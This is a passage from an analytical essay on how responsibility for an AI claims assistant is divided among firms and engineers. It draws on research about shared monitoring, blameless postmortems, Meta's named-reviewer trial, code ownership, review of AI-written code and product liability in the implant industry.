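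Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates a guard force on a computer, based on Sagan's hypotheses. In the simulation, common-mode errors made security worse as the force grew, while shirking wasted effort and aggravated those errors. Overcompensation alone did not reduce security. The simulation helps show how the mechanisms might combine, but not how much real guards shirk, because that is one of its assumptions.

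*Redundant Automation Monitoring* reports an experiment in which people monitored an automated system alone or in teams. Team members who expected no feedback on their own work made fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people working alone, and a team's combined results were no better than one person's. When team members expected individual feedback, each did about as well as a person working alone, and teams found more failures than individuals.

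Sharing a task with a machine may have a similar effect. Robohub describes an experiment in which people inspected products for about 90 minutes and found fewer defects when they worked with a robot. The researchers warned that motivation might fall further during a full shift. An insurance clerk who checks an assistant's refusals does the same kind of work for much longer.

Checks work much better when the people doing them cannot rely on each other. The Association for Psychological Science's *Harnessing the Power of the Crowd Could Improve Screening Accuracy* describes experiments in which people looked for weapons in images of luggage or for signs of disease in breast scans. Combining the judgements of two people who did not know they were working together greatly improved detection. Neither could leave the work to the other, and they tended to miss different things.

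*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for people and AI. A person and an AI system each judge a case independently, and if they disagree, a second person decides. The first person never sees the AI's answer, so she cannot simply approve it. An insurer could apply this to a sample of claims, with a clerk deciding each one before seeing the assistant's decision. This would cost more than asking the clerk to approve refusals, but disagreements would soon have revealed the date error.

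Hospitals often use "double check" for both kinds of checking. Human Reliability (2024) cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that double-checking medicines leads to fewer errors than a single check. It also notes that independence appears critical, because a nurse who hears a colleague's answer first is more likely to confirm it.

Full independence is hard to achieve even with machines. The first Ariane 5 rocket, launched in 1996, had two guidance computers running the same software. One shut down because a number was too large for it to handle, and the other shut down for the same reason. Downer reports that in experiments, differently designed backups were safer than identical ones, but less safe than fully independent ones would be. An insurer that used a second copy of the lab's model to review the first would probably get the same wrong date twice. Comparing the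 dates in ordinary code would avoid that weakness.

### What blame does to reporting

People can correct a divided duty only if somebody admits that it went undone. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the task force commander first ordered a safety investigation, in which witnesses are promised confidentiality. Later the same day, the US Secretary of Defense ordered an accident investigation instead, because the public would learn more from it. GAO reports that the military then investigated 14 officers for possible offences. A court-martial acquitted one, the senior director on the AWACS. Ten others received reprimands or milder letters, and three faced no action.

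These proceedings made the evidence less reliable. Leveson and colleagues note that the F-15 pilots' explanations right after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later, when they faced possible charges of negligent homicide. The researchers also could not establish what the controllers and surveillance crew had believed their duties were, partly because of the threat of court-martial. Everyone had a reason to say the task was someone else's. But a confidential inquiry would have left the victims' families knowing less.

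Denmark changed its law to encourage pilots and air traffic controllers to report their mistakes, because fear of punishment and press coverage had discouraged them from doing so. Under the 2001 law, they must report incidents, but the authorities cannot punish them for what they report and must keep it confidential. The protection does not cover accidents, sabotage or gross negligence. *The Creation of an Aviation Safety Reporting Culture in Danish Air Traffic Control* (Peter Nørbjerg, 2003) reports that the air traffic control provider received 20 reports in the first 24 hours and 980 in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

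Nearly all of the increase must come from incidents that controllers would previously have kept to themselves, since carelessness surely did not rise 65-fold in a year. The law also made reporting easier and made failing to report an offence, so we cannot attribute the whole change to immunity. More reports do not prove that flights became safer, although managers need to know about a fault before they can fix it.

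Amy Edmondson came across the same problem in hospitals. In *Learning from Mistakes is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), she compared eight nursing units in two hospitals and expected the better-led teams to make fewer medication errors, but their recorded error rates were higher. Rates across the units ranged from about 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient-days. An observer who did not know the figures then visited the units and found that nurses in some talked openly about mistakes, while nurses in others feared punishment. The more open units tended to have higher recorded rates.

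Edmondson concluded that good leadership probably made nurses more willing to reveal errors. Eight units are too few to settle this, and nobody could count the errors that stayed hidden. But the study is a strong warning to any company that ranks its teams by the number of incidents they report, because an AI lab that did so might reward a team for never mentioning a bad update.

### Blameless reviews and the case for consequences

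Some software companies, including Google, apply the same reasoning in blameless reviews, also called blameless postmortems. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). After a failure, the engineers involved explain without fear of punishment what they did and when, and what they saw, expected and assumed. Reviewers try to find out why an action made sense to the engineer at the time. If they only concluded that someone had been careless, the next person in the same position might well make the same mistake.

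In the claims case, such a review could ask each of the twelve readers of the release note what they had expected the others to do. If they could lose their jobs over the answer, few would say that they had expected the consultancy to handle it.

Critics reply that people who face no consequences may stop feeling obliged to act. Bovens's definition of accountability, which requires that consequences be possible, partly supports them, as does some of the evidence on the Black Hawk shootdown. About a week before the shootdown, F-15 pilots at first ignored an order from the AWACS command officer to break off an intercept. The director of operations then reminded pilots orally that they had to report to that officer. On 14 April the pilots again made no such report, and officials later told GAO that discipline among F-15 crews had been poor. Nobody knows whether a penalty after the first incident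 would have changed what happened in the second.

Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost made a similar argument about medicine in *Balancing "No Blame" with Accountability in Patient Safety* (2009). They thought hospitals should respond to most errors by improving systems, but should penalise doctors who repeatedly ignored a sound rule, such as washing their hands, after the hospital had made it easy to follow. Reason also rejected a general amnesty. As one test, he recommended asking whether a colleague with the same training would probably have done the same thing in the same situation. If so, punishing the individual is unlikely to prevent a repeat.

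Supporters of blameless reviews can accept much of this. Allspaw wrote that Etsy's engineers were still responsible for helping the company become safer, and they had to explain themselves in front of colleagues. That meets much of Bovens's definition, even if nobody loses pay. In the monitoring experiment, too, expecting individual feedback was enough to restore people's effort. Denmark kept a penalty but moved it from making a mistake to failing to report one.

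An insurer could follow the Danish example by protecting an engineer who promptly reports a missed re-test, while disciplining one who hides a failed test or repeatedly skips a test despite having the time and tools to run it. This is harder to arrange between companies, because the lab's lawyers may advise its engineers not to admit anything that the insurer could use in court. US law partly protects accident investigators from this problem by barring NTSB reports as evidence in civil claims for damages. The four firms behind the claims assistant could put a similar rule for joint reviews in their contracts, but it would not bind the customers or a regulator.

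## Which assignments change what engineers do?

Blameless reviews and penalties both come after a duty has been missed. In spring 2023, Meta tested whether naming a person in advance gets a task done sooner.

### Meta's trial of named reviewers

At Meta, a second engineer must review every code change before it goes into a product. The engineer who wrote the change chooses the reviewers, and may choose a whole team if she doesn't know who would be best or doesn't mind who does it. In *Improving Code Reviewer Recommendation*, Rigby, Rogers and colleagues (2023) suspected that changes assigned to a team waited longer because each member expected a colleague to review them.

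The researchers randomly divided 12,500 authors into two equal groups and left the process unchanged for one. In the other group, whenever an author chose only a team to review a change, software also named one engineer, picked at random from the three it ranked most suitable. Time in review fell by 11.6 per cent (*p* well below 0.01), or about 70 minutes for a change that would otherwise have spent ten hours in review. Time in review includes waiting for a reviewer but not the time the author spends reworking the change.

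Named reviewers might have been faster because they were less careful, so Rigby and colleagues recorded how long reviewers looked at each change. They found no detectable difference (*p* = 0.37). One developer objected that naming people would take time away from their other reviews, so the researchers checked the changes that already had a named reviewer and found no significant slowdown. Meta then began naming a reviewer for every change that was assigned only to a team.

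Meta assigned authors to the groups at random, so this is good evidence that naming someone made reviews faster. But the researchers did not count bugs, outages or harm to users. Viewing time is a weak substitute for those measures, since an engineer can look at a page for ten minutes and still miss the fault. The researchers also studied only one firm, which has unusually detailed records of who reviews what.

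Code review at Meta also differs from the missing re-test in the claims case because Meta's engineers had to review each change eventually, and its author was waiting and could chase them. Nobody was waiting for the consultancy or the insurer to re-run the old claims. Naming an owner for the re-test might achieve more than at Meta, because nobody else would push for it, or less, because nobody would complain if the owner ignored it.

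### Why naming someone might speed up a review

Diffusion of responsibility is one explanation for the result. But naming a reviewer also settles who should start, which helps even when everyone on the team is willing but doesn't want to duplicate someone else's work. The software also chose a suitable reviewer, which an author who picked a team may not have been able to do.

An earlier trial suggests that better advice about whom to choose as a reviewer was not enough to shorten reviews. In 2022 Rigby and colleagues tested improved reviewer suggestions on 82,000 changes. One of the top three suggestions was an actual reviewer 73 per cent of the time, up from 59 per cent with the old software, and engineers clicked on suggestions 27 per cent more often. Time in review did not detectably change. The comparison with the later trial is imperfect because this one was not limited to changes that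 had only a team assigned.

Personal contact may account for some of the effect. Meta reports on its engineering blog that it built a bot to message the most likely reviewers of changes that had waited unusually long. Average time in review fell by 7 per cent, and the proportion of changes waiting more than three days fell by 12 per cent. A reviewer may notice a request addressed to her more easily than one addressed to her team, even if she feels no more responsible for it.

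The 11.6 per cent figure may also overstate the gain to the company as a whole. Rigby and colleagues randomised authors, but one reviewer could receive requests from authors in both groups. Reviewers may have dealt first with the requests that named them and left the other group's team requests for longer, which would widen the gap between the groups without increasing the amount of reviewing. The researchers' check on other reviews would not have revealed this, because it covered only changes that already had a named reviewer.

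Another of their trials shows what engineers do when they disagree with an assignment. The company wanted to spread reviews more evenly, so for half of 28,000 authors the software ranked less busy reviewers higher in its suggestions. In a simulation on past reviews, this had cut the top-ranked reviewer's workload by 73 per cent. In practice the workload fell by only 18 per cent, because authors often passed over the first name when that person lacked experience. They chose the top suggestion for 20 per cent of changes instead of 30 per cent. If a manager appoints an unsuitable owner for a component, colleagues will probably keep asking the person who understands it.

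### Code ownership and bugs

Researchers have much more evidence on ownership and bugs than on named reviewers, but most of it is correlational. They usually define a component's owner as the person who made the most changes to it, whether or not a manager assigned them to it.

*Don't Touch My Code!* (Bird, Nagappan and colleagues, 2011) examined Windows Vista and Windows 7. Components had more faults before release and more failures afterwards when many people had each made less than 5 per cent of the changes, and fewer when one person had made a large share. *An Analysis of the Effect of Code Ownership on Software Quality* (Gall, Devanbu and colleagues, 2010) had found a similar relationship in Vista, the programming tool Eclipse and the Firefox browser, though its strength varied.

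Managers had a practical reason to want to know this. According to the opening page of the 2011 paper, reproduced in Bacchelli's *Socio-technical Aspects in Software Systems*, a company can change ownership through its policies, unlike some other features associated with bugs. If ownership made little difference, a company could let people work wherever it needed them, without waiting for the one person in charge of each component.

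Greiler, Herzig and Czerwonka (2015), in *Code Ownership and Software Quality*, repeated the analysis on Office, Office 365, Exchange and Windows. They looked at individual files and folders, because a Windows component can contain hundreds of files and a manager can't easily give it one owner. Files in which nobody had made at least half the changes had, on average, six times as many bugs as the others.

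Ownership was linked to bugs, but when Greiler and colleagues used it alone to predict which files had bugs, they found only 38 per cent of the buggy files. About three-quarters of the files they flagged were buggy (a median precision of 0.74). Predictions for folders were better, with a precision of 0.76 and 60 per cent of the buggy folders found.

Greiler and colleagues also interviewed six engineers from Office, where managers discouraged strong individual ownership. Engineers there worked on many different files, but an expert in the area always heard about a change and approved it. They worried when they discovered that several people had been changing a file they thought belonged to one person, but not about files they had meant to share. The researchers therefore advise companies to find an owner for files with unclear accountability, but advise against imposing strong ownership everywhere,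 because it stops other engineers from learning the code.

Foucault, Teyton and colleagues (2015), in *On the Usefulness of Ownership Metrics in Open-Source Software Projects*, were more sceptical. They studied seven projects in six programming languages and identified bug fixes by hand because automatic methods make many mistakes. In five of the seven, modules where one developer had made a larger share of the changes had significantly fewer bug fixes. But in every project the best predictor of bug fixes was a simpler measure: the amount of code, the number of changes or the number of developers. In five projects, the main developer's share added almost nothing to the prediction.

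This weakens the case for measuring ownership more than it weakens the case against having too many contributors. The number of developers is a rough measure of how widely people share a module. In these projects it correlated so closely with the number of minor contributors (0.90 to 0.996) that Foucault and colleagues could not tell which of the two mattered.

The pattern does not hold everywhere. *Examining Ownership Models in Software Teams* (Koana, Le and colleagues, 2024) analysed nine projects at Brightsquid, a Canadian company that provides secure messaging for health care. It found no strong link between bugs and either the number of minor contributors or the total number of developers, but it did find a link between bugs and the number of major contributors.

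### Why the correlation may mislead

Difficult code attracts bugs, and it may also attract more developers. Suppose a product has 100 complicated files and 100 simple ones. Half of the complicated files have a bug, as do a tenth of the simple ones, regardless of who owns them. Developers share most of the complicated files, while most of the simple files have one main owner. These invented numbers produce the following pattern:

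| Type of file | Shared files with a bug | Single-owner files with a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Complicated | 40 of 80 | 10 of 20 |
| Simple | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 |
| All files | 42 of 100 | 18 of 100 |

Overall, shared files are more than twice as likely to have a bug as files with a single owner, but ownership has no effect on bugs. Giving every shared file a single owner would not prevent any bugs.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing files of similar size or with similar numbers of changes. Greiler and colleagues found that a model based only on the number of edits predicted bugs much worse than their ownership measures did. But no measure captures everything that makes code difficult. Causation can also run the other way, because more people may edit a file when it has many bugs to fix. Greiler and colleagues left bug fixes out when they calculated ownership and got similar results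 when they included them, so reverse causation is unlikely to explain their whole finding.

Even if concentrated ownership reduces bugs, that may be because the owners know the code. Someone who has written most of a file usually understands it, while a newly appointed owner may never have opened it. Appointing someone makes them responsible for the file but doesn't give them the years of experience that the studies were partly measuring.

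Counting changes also misses people who look after code without writing it. *Code Ownership Revisited* (2016), a summary on the software research website It Will Never Work in Theory, describes a study of six releases of two large systems, Qt and OpenStack. Of the developers involved with a module, 67 to 86 per cent had reviewed its changes but written none of them. At Meta, too, having previously changed the files contributed only about 5 per cent of the reviewer software's predictive power, while the time a person had spent looking at the same author's earlier changes contributed 34 per cent.

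The direct test would enforce ownership in some teams, chosen at random, and count the bugs that follow. *Code Ownership* (2024) reported that no study had examined whether enforcing strong ownership lowers the risk of defects. The Windows findings are a reason to try enforcing ownership, and Meta's trial is a reason to expect faster responses, but neither shows that a named owner makes software safer.

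### Telling an engineer what to do

An engineer can own a whole task and still leave out the part that protects other people. Alena Naiakshina and co-authors showed this with passwords. A website should store only a scrambled version of each password, made with a method that is slow to reverse, so that a thief who copies the database can't simply read the passwords.

In a study published in 2018, researchers asked 40 computer science students to write the code that registers users on a website. They told half of the students to store the passwords securely and did not mention security to the others. Fourteen of the 20 students with the instruction attempted a secure solution. Only two of the 20 without it did, and neither succeeded.

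Some students said they would have stored the passwords securely for a real company. Naiakshina and co-authors tested this in 2019 by hiring 43 freelance developers online, who believed they were working for a real client. Eighteen first submitted code that stored passwords as plain text, and 15 of those had received no instruction about security. In 2020 the researchers repeated the study with developers employed by German companies. The company developers did better than the students and freelancers, but an instruction about security still made a significant difference.

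Diffusion of responsibility can't easily explain these results, because each developer worked alone and had nobody else to leave password security to. Many did not treat security as part of the task. An owner whose job description says "make sure the assistant works" could overlook the re-test in the same way. An owner whose job description says "re-run the old claims after every model update, and stop automatic refusals if any result changes" has much less room to overlook it.

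Specific instructions still can't supply missing knowledge. The researchers asked the freelancers who had stored passwords in plain text to try again. In the end, only 12 of the 43 used bcrypt or PBKDF2, which are designed for storing passwords. Eight used Base64, an encoding that anyone can reverse in seconds, and may well have believed that they had secured the passwords.

General principles seem to have less effect on what engineers do than specific instructions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios and asked what they would do in each. Telling participants to consider the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, had no observed effect compared with a control group.

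The participants only stated what they would do, and people who want to look ethical may choose the respectable answer whether or not they have read a code. That would leave the code little room to improve their answers. The experiment also tested the effect of reading the code once, not of working for years in a company that enforces it. Still, the result suggests that an AI lab should not expect much from emailing its principles to engineers.

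McNamara and colleagues found that participants who knew a news story about an unethical practice were less likely to say they would do the same, though the sample was very small (It Will Never Work in Theory, 2022). Such a story describes a particular act and its consequences, so it may work more like the password instruction than like a general principle. However, the researchers did not control who knew the stories, and people who already care about ethics may read more of them.

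### Answering for the process or for the outcome

An engineer may behave differently if she expects to explain herself later. Psychologists distinguish process accountability, where a person has to justify how she reached a decision, from outcome accountability, where she answers only for how it turned out.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments and concluded that accountability often fails to improve judgement and can make it worse. People are most likely to think carefully and self-critically when they learn, before forming an opinion, that they will have to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. It also helps if the audience is well informed, cares about accuracy, has a legitimate reason to ask, and is more interested in the process than in a particular result.

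Each condition guards against an easier way to satisfy the audience. People who know what the audience wants can just agree with it. People who learn of the audience only after deciding tend to defend their decision. Answering for outcomes can also lead people to defend their decisions, because admitting that a decision was wrong means admitting to a bad result. In a 1992 experiment by Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw, people chose an investment and then learned that it was doing badly. Those who expected to be evaluated on their decision process then put less additional money into it than those who expected to be evaluated on the results.

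These findings lead to several predictions about code reviewers. A reviewer who knows from the start that a colleague may ask what she checked, and why she thought it was enough, will probably review more carefully. A reviewer who is held accountable only if a change fails may resist withdrawing one she has approved. If a reviewer's manager has made clear that a change must go out this week, she may look for reasons to approve it, even if she has to document them thoroughly.

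Meta's trial created little accountability of either kind. The assigned reviewer knew her name was on the request, but nobody asked her to explain her reasoning or tied the request to later failures. On Lerner and Tetlock's account, she might well respond sooner without thinking harder. The unchanged viewing time fits this prediction, though it could also mean reviewers were already careful enough.

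Under process accountability, the owner of the claims assistant's re-test would record which claims she ran, which results changed and why she let the assistant continue. Someone who knows the product but has no stake in the launch should then question her about a few of these decisions. Without the questions, she may just learn to write a convincing record. Most of the evidence comes from short laboratory tasks, so a company would need to try this with its own engineers before relying on it.

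Accountability for outcomes also gives slower feedback than accountability for process. A serious failure may occur months after a review, or never, so a manager who judges only outcomes will usually have nothing to judge. A lucky reviewer who checks nothing could have a perfect record for years. Outcomes still matter, because a company needs to know whether its checks catch faults. It could find out sooner by planting known faults in test copies of the system and seeing which ones reviewers notice.

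### AI-written code and twice as many reviews

Since Meta's trial, coding agents have greatly increased the amount of code that needs review. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of using AI to double each engineer's output within a year, measured by accepted pull requests (proposed code changes). The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

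The company met its aim of doubling output. The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, when the company labelled about 90 per cent of them as AI-authored. Total volume grew 3.1-fold because the number of active developers also rose. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The median length of a change also rose, from 35 lines to 61.

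| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests also grew, so the number with no human review rose more than the percentages suggest. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, about 11 had no human review. By April 2026 there were 310 for every earlier 100, and about 99 of those (32 per cent) had no human review, a roughly ninefold increase.

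The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. She seems to have had a fairly fixed amount of attention and to have given little of it to the extra changes. But a reviewer can read a change thoroughly and approve it without comment, so these figures don't measure how many of the silent approvals were superficial.

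Diffusion of responsibility may have contributed, since a reviewer might feel less need to check a change after seeing that an AI system has checked it. But the company also chose to send changes through automated review and, late in the study, to approve some automatically. Their employer has removed the duty, so engineers who follow that policy are not leaving it to others.

The share of changes that the company later reversed stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and problems with maintaining the code. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and the figures on review show a trend at one company, with no comparison group.

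Reviewers did not neglect AI-written changes in a study by He and colleagues. Compared with other pull requests by the same author in the same month, the AI-written ones were no less likely to get a human review, received about 9 per cent more human comments, and took about 20 per cent longer from first review to acceptance.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found something similar in the public code of 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80 per cent of changes without signs of AI use had a formal review by someone other than the author. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very productive people seem to account for much of it. Among "fleet operators", the paper's term for some of the heaviest users of coding agents, the rate fell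 below 30 per cent. Their rate was only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before they used agents, so AI doesn't explain all of their low rate.

Both studies suggest that volume matters more than whether a person or a machine wrote a change. Research cited by He and colleagues found that AI assistance can weaken developers' ownership and understanding of their code. An engineer who opens 44 pull requests a month is still the named author of each, but she may know much less about them than the main contributors to Windows knew about theirs.

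### Whether a named reviewer still works at that volume

Naming a reviewer settles who should review a change, but doesn't give that person more time to do it. In Meta's trial, the named engineers apparently had enough spare time to respond sooner without slowing other reviews, but a reviewer whose load has doubled may not.

Suppose a reviewer has ten hours a week and 20 changes to review, which gives her half an hour for each. If the number rises to 40, she can spend 15 minutes on each, or spend half an hour on 20 and skip the rest. Suppose also that she catches 60 per cent of serious faults in half an hour and 40 per cent in 15 minutes. The following figures are invented. In the last row, the riskier half of the changes contains 80 per cent of the faults.

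| How she divides ten hours | Share of serious faults she catches |
|---|---|
| 20 changes, 30 minutes each | 60% |
| 40 changes, 15 minutes each | 40% |
| 40 changes, 30 minutes each for a random half | 0.5 × 60% = 30% |
| 40 changes, 30 minutes each for the riskier half | 0.8 × 60% = 48% |

In each of the last three rows, she could be the named reviewer on all 40 changes. The rows differ in whether somebody has decided which changes deserve her time. Even in the best of the three, she catches fewer faults than she did before the volume doubled, so the company would also need more reviewers, better automated tests or fewer changes.

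He and colleagues recommend that companies set targets for how many changes people review and how thoroughly, as well as for output. They also advise deciding in advance which changes may go ahead without human review and tracking the code that people no longer read. Someone needs to be responsible for these decisions, because a reviewer can't safely ignore half of her queue on her own initiative, and an engineering manager whose only target is output has little reason to let her.

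Without such decisions, naming a reviewer could make matters worse. The record would contain a human approval for every change, and a manager could take this as evidence that people were still checking the code. After a failure, the company could blame a reviewer who never had time to find the fault, which would put her in Elish's moral crumple zone. A company can look for this risk by comparing the number of changes each reviewer approves with the hours she has for reviewing.

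Naming a reviewer therefore probably still works for a limited number of changes that the company has flagged as risky. Nobody has repeated Meta's trial under the load that He and colleagues describe. A useful repeat would vary whether a reviewer is named and how many changes each reviewer gets, and would measure how many planted faults reviewers find and how many hours they take.

### The schemes compared

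Each of these studies assigned work inside one organisation, gave tasks to individuals, or counted who had written what. None randomly assigned duties between a model provider, an integrator and a deployer, so they offer only indirect evidence about dividing responsibility between firms. The last column rates the evidence that the scheme itself caused the effect.

| Scheme | Behaviour measured | Effect | Strength of evidence |
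|---|---|---|---|
| Naming one reviewer as well as a team | Time in review | Fell 11.6%, with no detectable change in viewing time | Strong for speed at one firm; none on defects |
| Better suggestions of reviewers | Time in review | No detectable change | Strong at one firm, but not limited to team requests |
| Personal reminders to likely reviewers | Average time in review | Fell 7% | Moderate; one company's report of its own experiment |
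| One main contributor per component | Bugs and failures | Fewer in most studies, little or no link in some | Weak, because the studies are correlational |
| A specific instruction to store passwords securely | Attempts at secure storage by students | 14 of 20, against 2 of 20 without it | Strong for this task; later studies of professionals agree |
| Telling developers to consider an ethics code | Stated choices in 11 scenarios | No observed effect | Moderate for stated choices; none on conduct at work |
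| Having to explain how one decided | Quality of judgement in experiments | Better under particular conditions | Moderate in laboratories; little on engineers |
| A target of doubling output with AI | Share of changes with a human review | Fell from 89% to 68% | Moderate for the trend at one firm; weak on its cause |

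## Does liability on firms reach their engineers?

A manager can name a reviewer or give an engineer a specific instruction, but a court usually just orders the firm to pay, and the firm decides whether anyone's work should change. Liability can make an engineer more careful only through several steps, any of which can fail.

| Step | What has to happen | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Court or regulator | Somebody traces the harm to the firm and brings a case | Nobody can tell whose component caused the harm, or the law gives no right to compensation |
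| Firm's expected cost | The firm expects to bear much of the loss | Insurance or another firm's indemnity covers it, or the firm is too small to pay |
| Management | Managers order a precaution, pay for it and make releases depend on it | They raise prices, change the contract or stop selling instead |
| Engineer | The engineer takes the precaution and acts on the result | She lacks time, information or authority, or only fills in the form |

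Two gaps in liability can together remove a firm's financial reason to test, even if neither would alone. Suppose the consultancy behind the claims assistant had to pay the full €200,000 cost of a fault like the date error. On the invented figures used earlier, re-running old claims costs €2,000 per update and saves the consultancy an expected €9,000, so it would run the test. If claimants could trace only half of these faults to the consultancy, the expected saving would fall to €4,500. If they could trace them all, but insurance covered 70 per cent of the bill at a premium that did not depend on testing, the saving would be €2,700. The test would still be worth running in either case. With both gaps, the saving would be €1,350, which is less than the test costs, so the consultancy would do better to skip it.

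A firm also cannot lose more than it has. If the consultancy would go bankrupt after paying €30,000, the test again saves it at most €1,350, even if a court awards millions.

Insurance and indemnities need not remove the incentive to test. A liability insurer could charge more to firms that don't test, and a lab that promised to cover a consultancy's losses would have its own reason to test. But managers who expect to bear a loss may find it cheaper to drop a customer than to require a precaution. Many suppliers to medical implant makers dropped them in the early 1990s.

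### Suppliers who left the implant market

In the 1980s Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw joint implants. Surgeons began to find that the implants were breaking up, and in June 1990 Vitek filed for bankruptcy, facing many lawsuits. Patients then sued DuPont, the chemical company that had supplied a polymer for the implants. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the polymer, and DuPont had earned a few thousand dollars from them in total. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but dealing with 651 lawsuits took ten years and cost more than $40 million.

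Galasso and Luo (2019), in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?*, studied how liability risk affected the medical implant industry. DuPont stopped selling materials for all permanent implants, and several other large suppliers left the market. In an industry survey, about 60 per cent of suppliers were unwilling to sell to implant makers and gave fear of lawsuits as their main reason. Many of the others demanded indemnities and proof that the buyer had the insurance and assets to honour them.

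Galasso and Luo explain the withdrawal with a simple model. Implant makers differ in how much they can afford to pay for a unit of material, from 0 to 1, so at a price *p* a fraction 1 − *p* of them buy it. Each unit sold also exposes the supplier to an expected liability cost of *l*. Ignoring production costs, the supplier's profit from implants is

(*p* − *l*)(1 − *p*)

which is highest when *p* = (1 + *l*)/2. Without liability, the price is 0.5 and half of the makers buy. If *l* is 0.5, the price rises to 0.75 and only a quarter buy. Once *l* reaches 1, no price makes the business profitable, and the supplier leaves. It gives up very little if most of its revenue comes from elsewhere. For polymer suppliers, the implant market was worth only 0.005 per cent of their revenue from other industries.

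To measure the effect on invention, Galasso and Luo compared US patents in implant categories with patents in other medical device categories from 1985 to 1995. They identified implant patents by searching the text, and counted a category as implants if at least 80 per cent of its patents were for implants. They left out jaw and breast implants, where most of the failures and lawsuits had occurred. The sample contained 46,645 patents in 2,696 categories.

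After 1990, each implant category averaged 0.56 fewer patents a year than it would have if implant patenting had followed the same trend as other devices, a fall of 36 per cent from the expected 1.54. Patenting in the two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and the gap widened as more suppliers withdrew. The fall was smaller among the six firms with the most patents, perhaps because they could afford to indemnify their suppliers or buy abroad.

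The supply of materials seems to have been an important cause of the fall in implant patenting, though not necessarily the only one. Implant makers' fear of lawsuits against themselves would not easily explain why American firms' implant patenting also fell relative to that of foreign firms, which faced the same liability law when they sold in the US but could more easily buy from foreign suppliers. Hospital data showed no significant drop in implant operations relative to other procedures, which suggests that patients had not lost confidence in implants.

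The polymer makers' own patenting did not detectably fall, even at DuPont. Their liability had instead changed the work of engineers at device companies. Witnesses told Congress that these companies were moving resources from new products to finding and securing materials for existing ones. Patent counts reflect the lost inventions but do not show whether the remaining implants became safer.

The Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which the US Congress passed in 1998, lets suppliers of raw materials and components for implants ask a court for early dismissal if they took no part in designing, testing or producing the implant and their material was not itself dangerous or defective. Four or five years later, American firms' implant patenting had recovered to its earlier level relative to other devices. Galasso and Luo call this evidence only suggestive, because device makers had also been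 looking for other materials and offering suppliers better indemnities and insurance. Patenting did not surge to make up for the missing years, so the inventions were probably lost rather than delayed.

Suppliers already had some legal protection before 1998, as DuPont's court victories show. But defending a lawsuit costs money even when the supplier wins, so a rule that quickly settles who can be sued may affect a firm's decisions as much as a rule about who finally pays.

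Liability does not generally reduce invention. Galasso and Luo cite a 1993 study by Viscusi and Moore, which found that large American firms with higher spending on liability insurance also tended to spend more on research. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found fewer medical device patents in states that had reduced doctors' liability. One explanation is that firms facing liability look for safer designs. Their *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) found that after lawsuits over medical devices, the sued firms and others in the same product category introduced fewer new products, but their patenting did not slow.

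### Model providers and volunteer tool builders

Galasso and Luo suggest that AI suppliers might withdraw in the same way. They expect this where a large supplier serves many markets, many of its customers are small enough to go bankrupt, and the firms cannot easily predict harms or divide responsibility for them by contract. Composite AI systems often meet all three conditions. If a lab responded to liability by forbidding insurers to use its model for claims, the consultancy's engineers would spend their time replacing the model instead of testing it.

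However, the comparison with DuPont fails in several ways. DuPont could abandon implants at almost no cost, but a lab that sells access to its models depends on the firms that build on them, so the lab could leave one risky line of business but not all of them. DuPont also had little to contribute to the design of a jaw implant, whereas a lab can test its model, delay an update or warn customers about a change. Liability is more likely to lead to useful precautions when the liable firm is able to take them.

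The 1998 law would be a poor template for hosted models. It protects suppliers that stay out of the design and testing of the finished product, which made sense for a polymer with thousands of uses. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* may already discourage labs from helping customers integrate their models, and the same protection would discourage them further. It would be better to protect labs on the condition that they disclose changes and cooperate with tests.

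Some implant makers had no other source for their materials, whereas an integrator can often switch models, although it must then test its product again. A lab also cannot take back weights that customers have already downloaded.

The volunteers who wrote the claims assistant's framework are more like the supplier that decides to leave in the model. They earn nothing from the insurer's use of their code, so even a small risk of a lawsuit gives them a financial reason to stop work. They also could not afford to compensate 400 customers. If they stopped, existing copies of the framework would still run, whereas an implant maker's supply of polymer eventually runs out, but new faults in the framework might go unfixed. Liability on the volunteers would therefore be unlikely to produce compensation or better testing, which supports the EU's decision to exempt non-commercial open-source software.

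### Executives who answer by name

A firm can pay a fine without any of its managers losing money. After the 2008 financial crisis, a British parliamentary commission concluded that "a buck that does not stop with an individual stops nowhere". It complained that senior bankers had avoided accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions.

Britain responded with the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which began for banks in March 2016 and covered insurers fully from December 2018. Each senior manager needs a regulator's approval and a written statement of responsibilities, and must take reasonable steps to control the part of the business they are responsible for. Regulators can fine managers who fail to take those steps. Firms must also certify each year that other staff in a position to cause significant harm are fit for their jobs.

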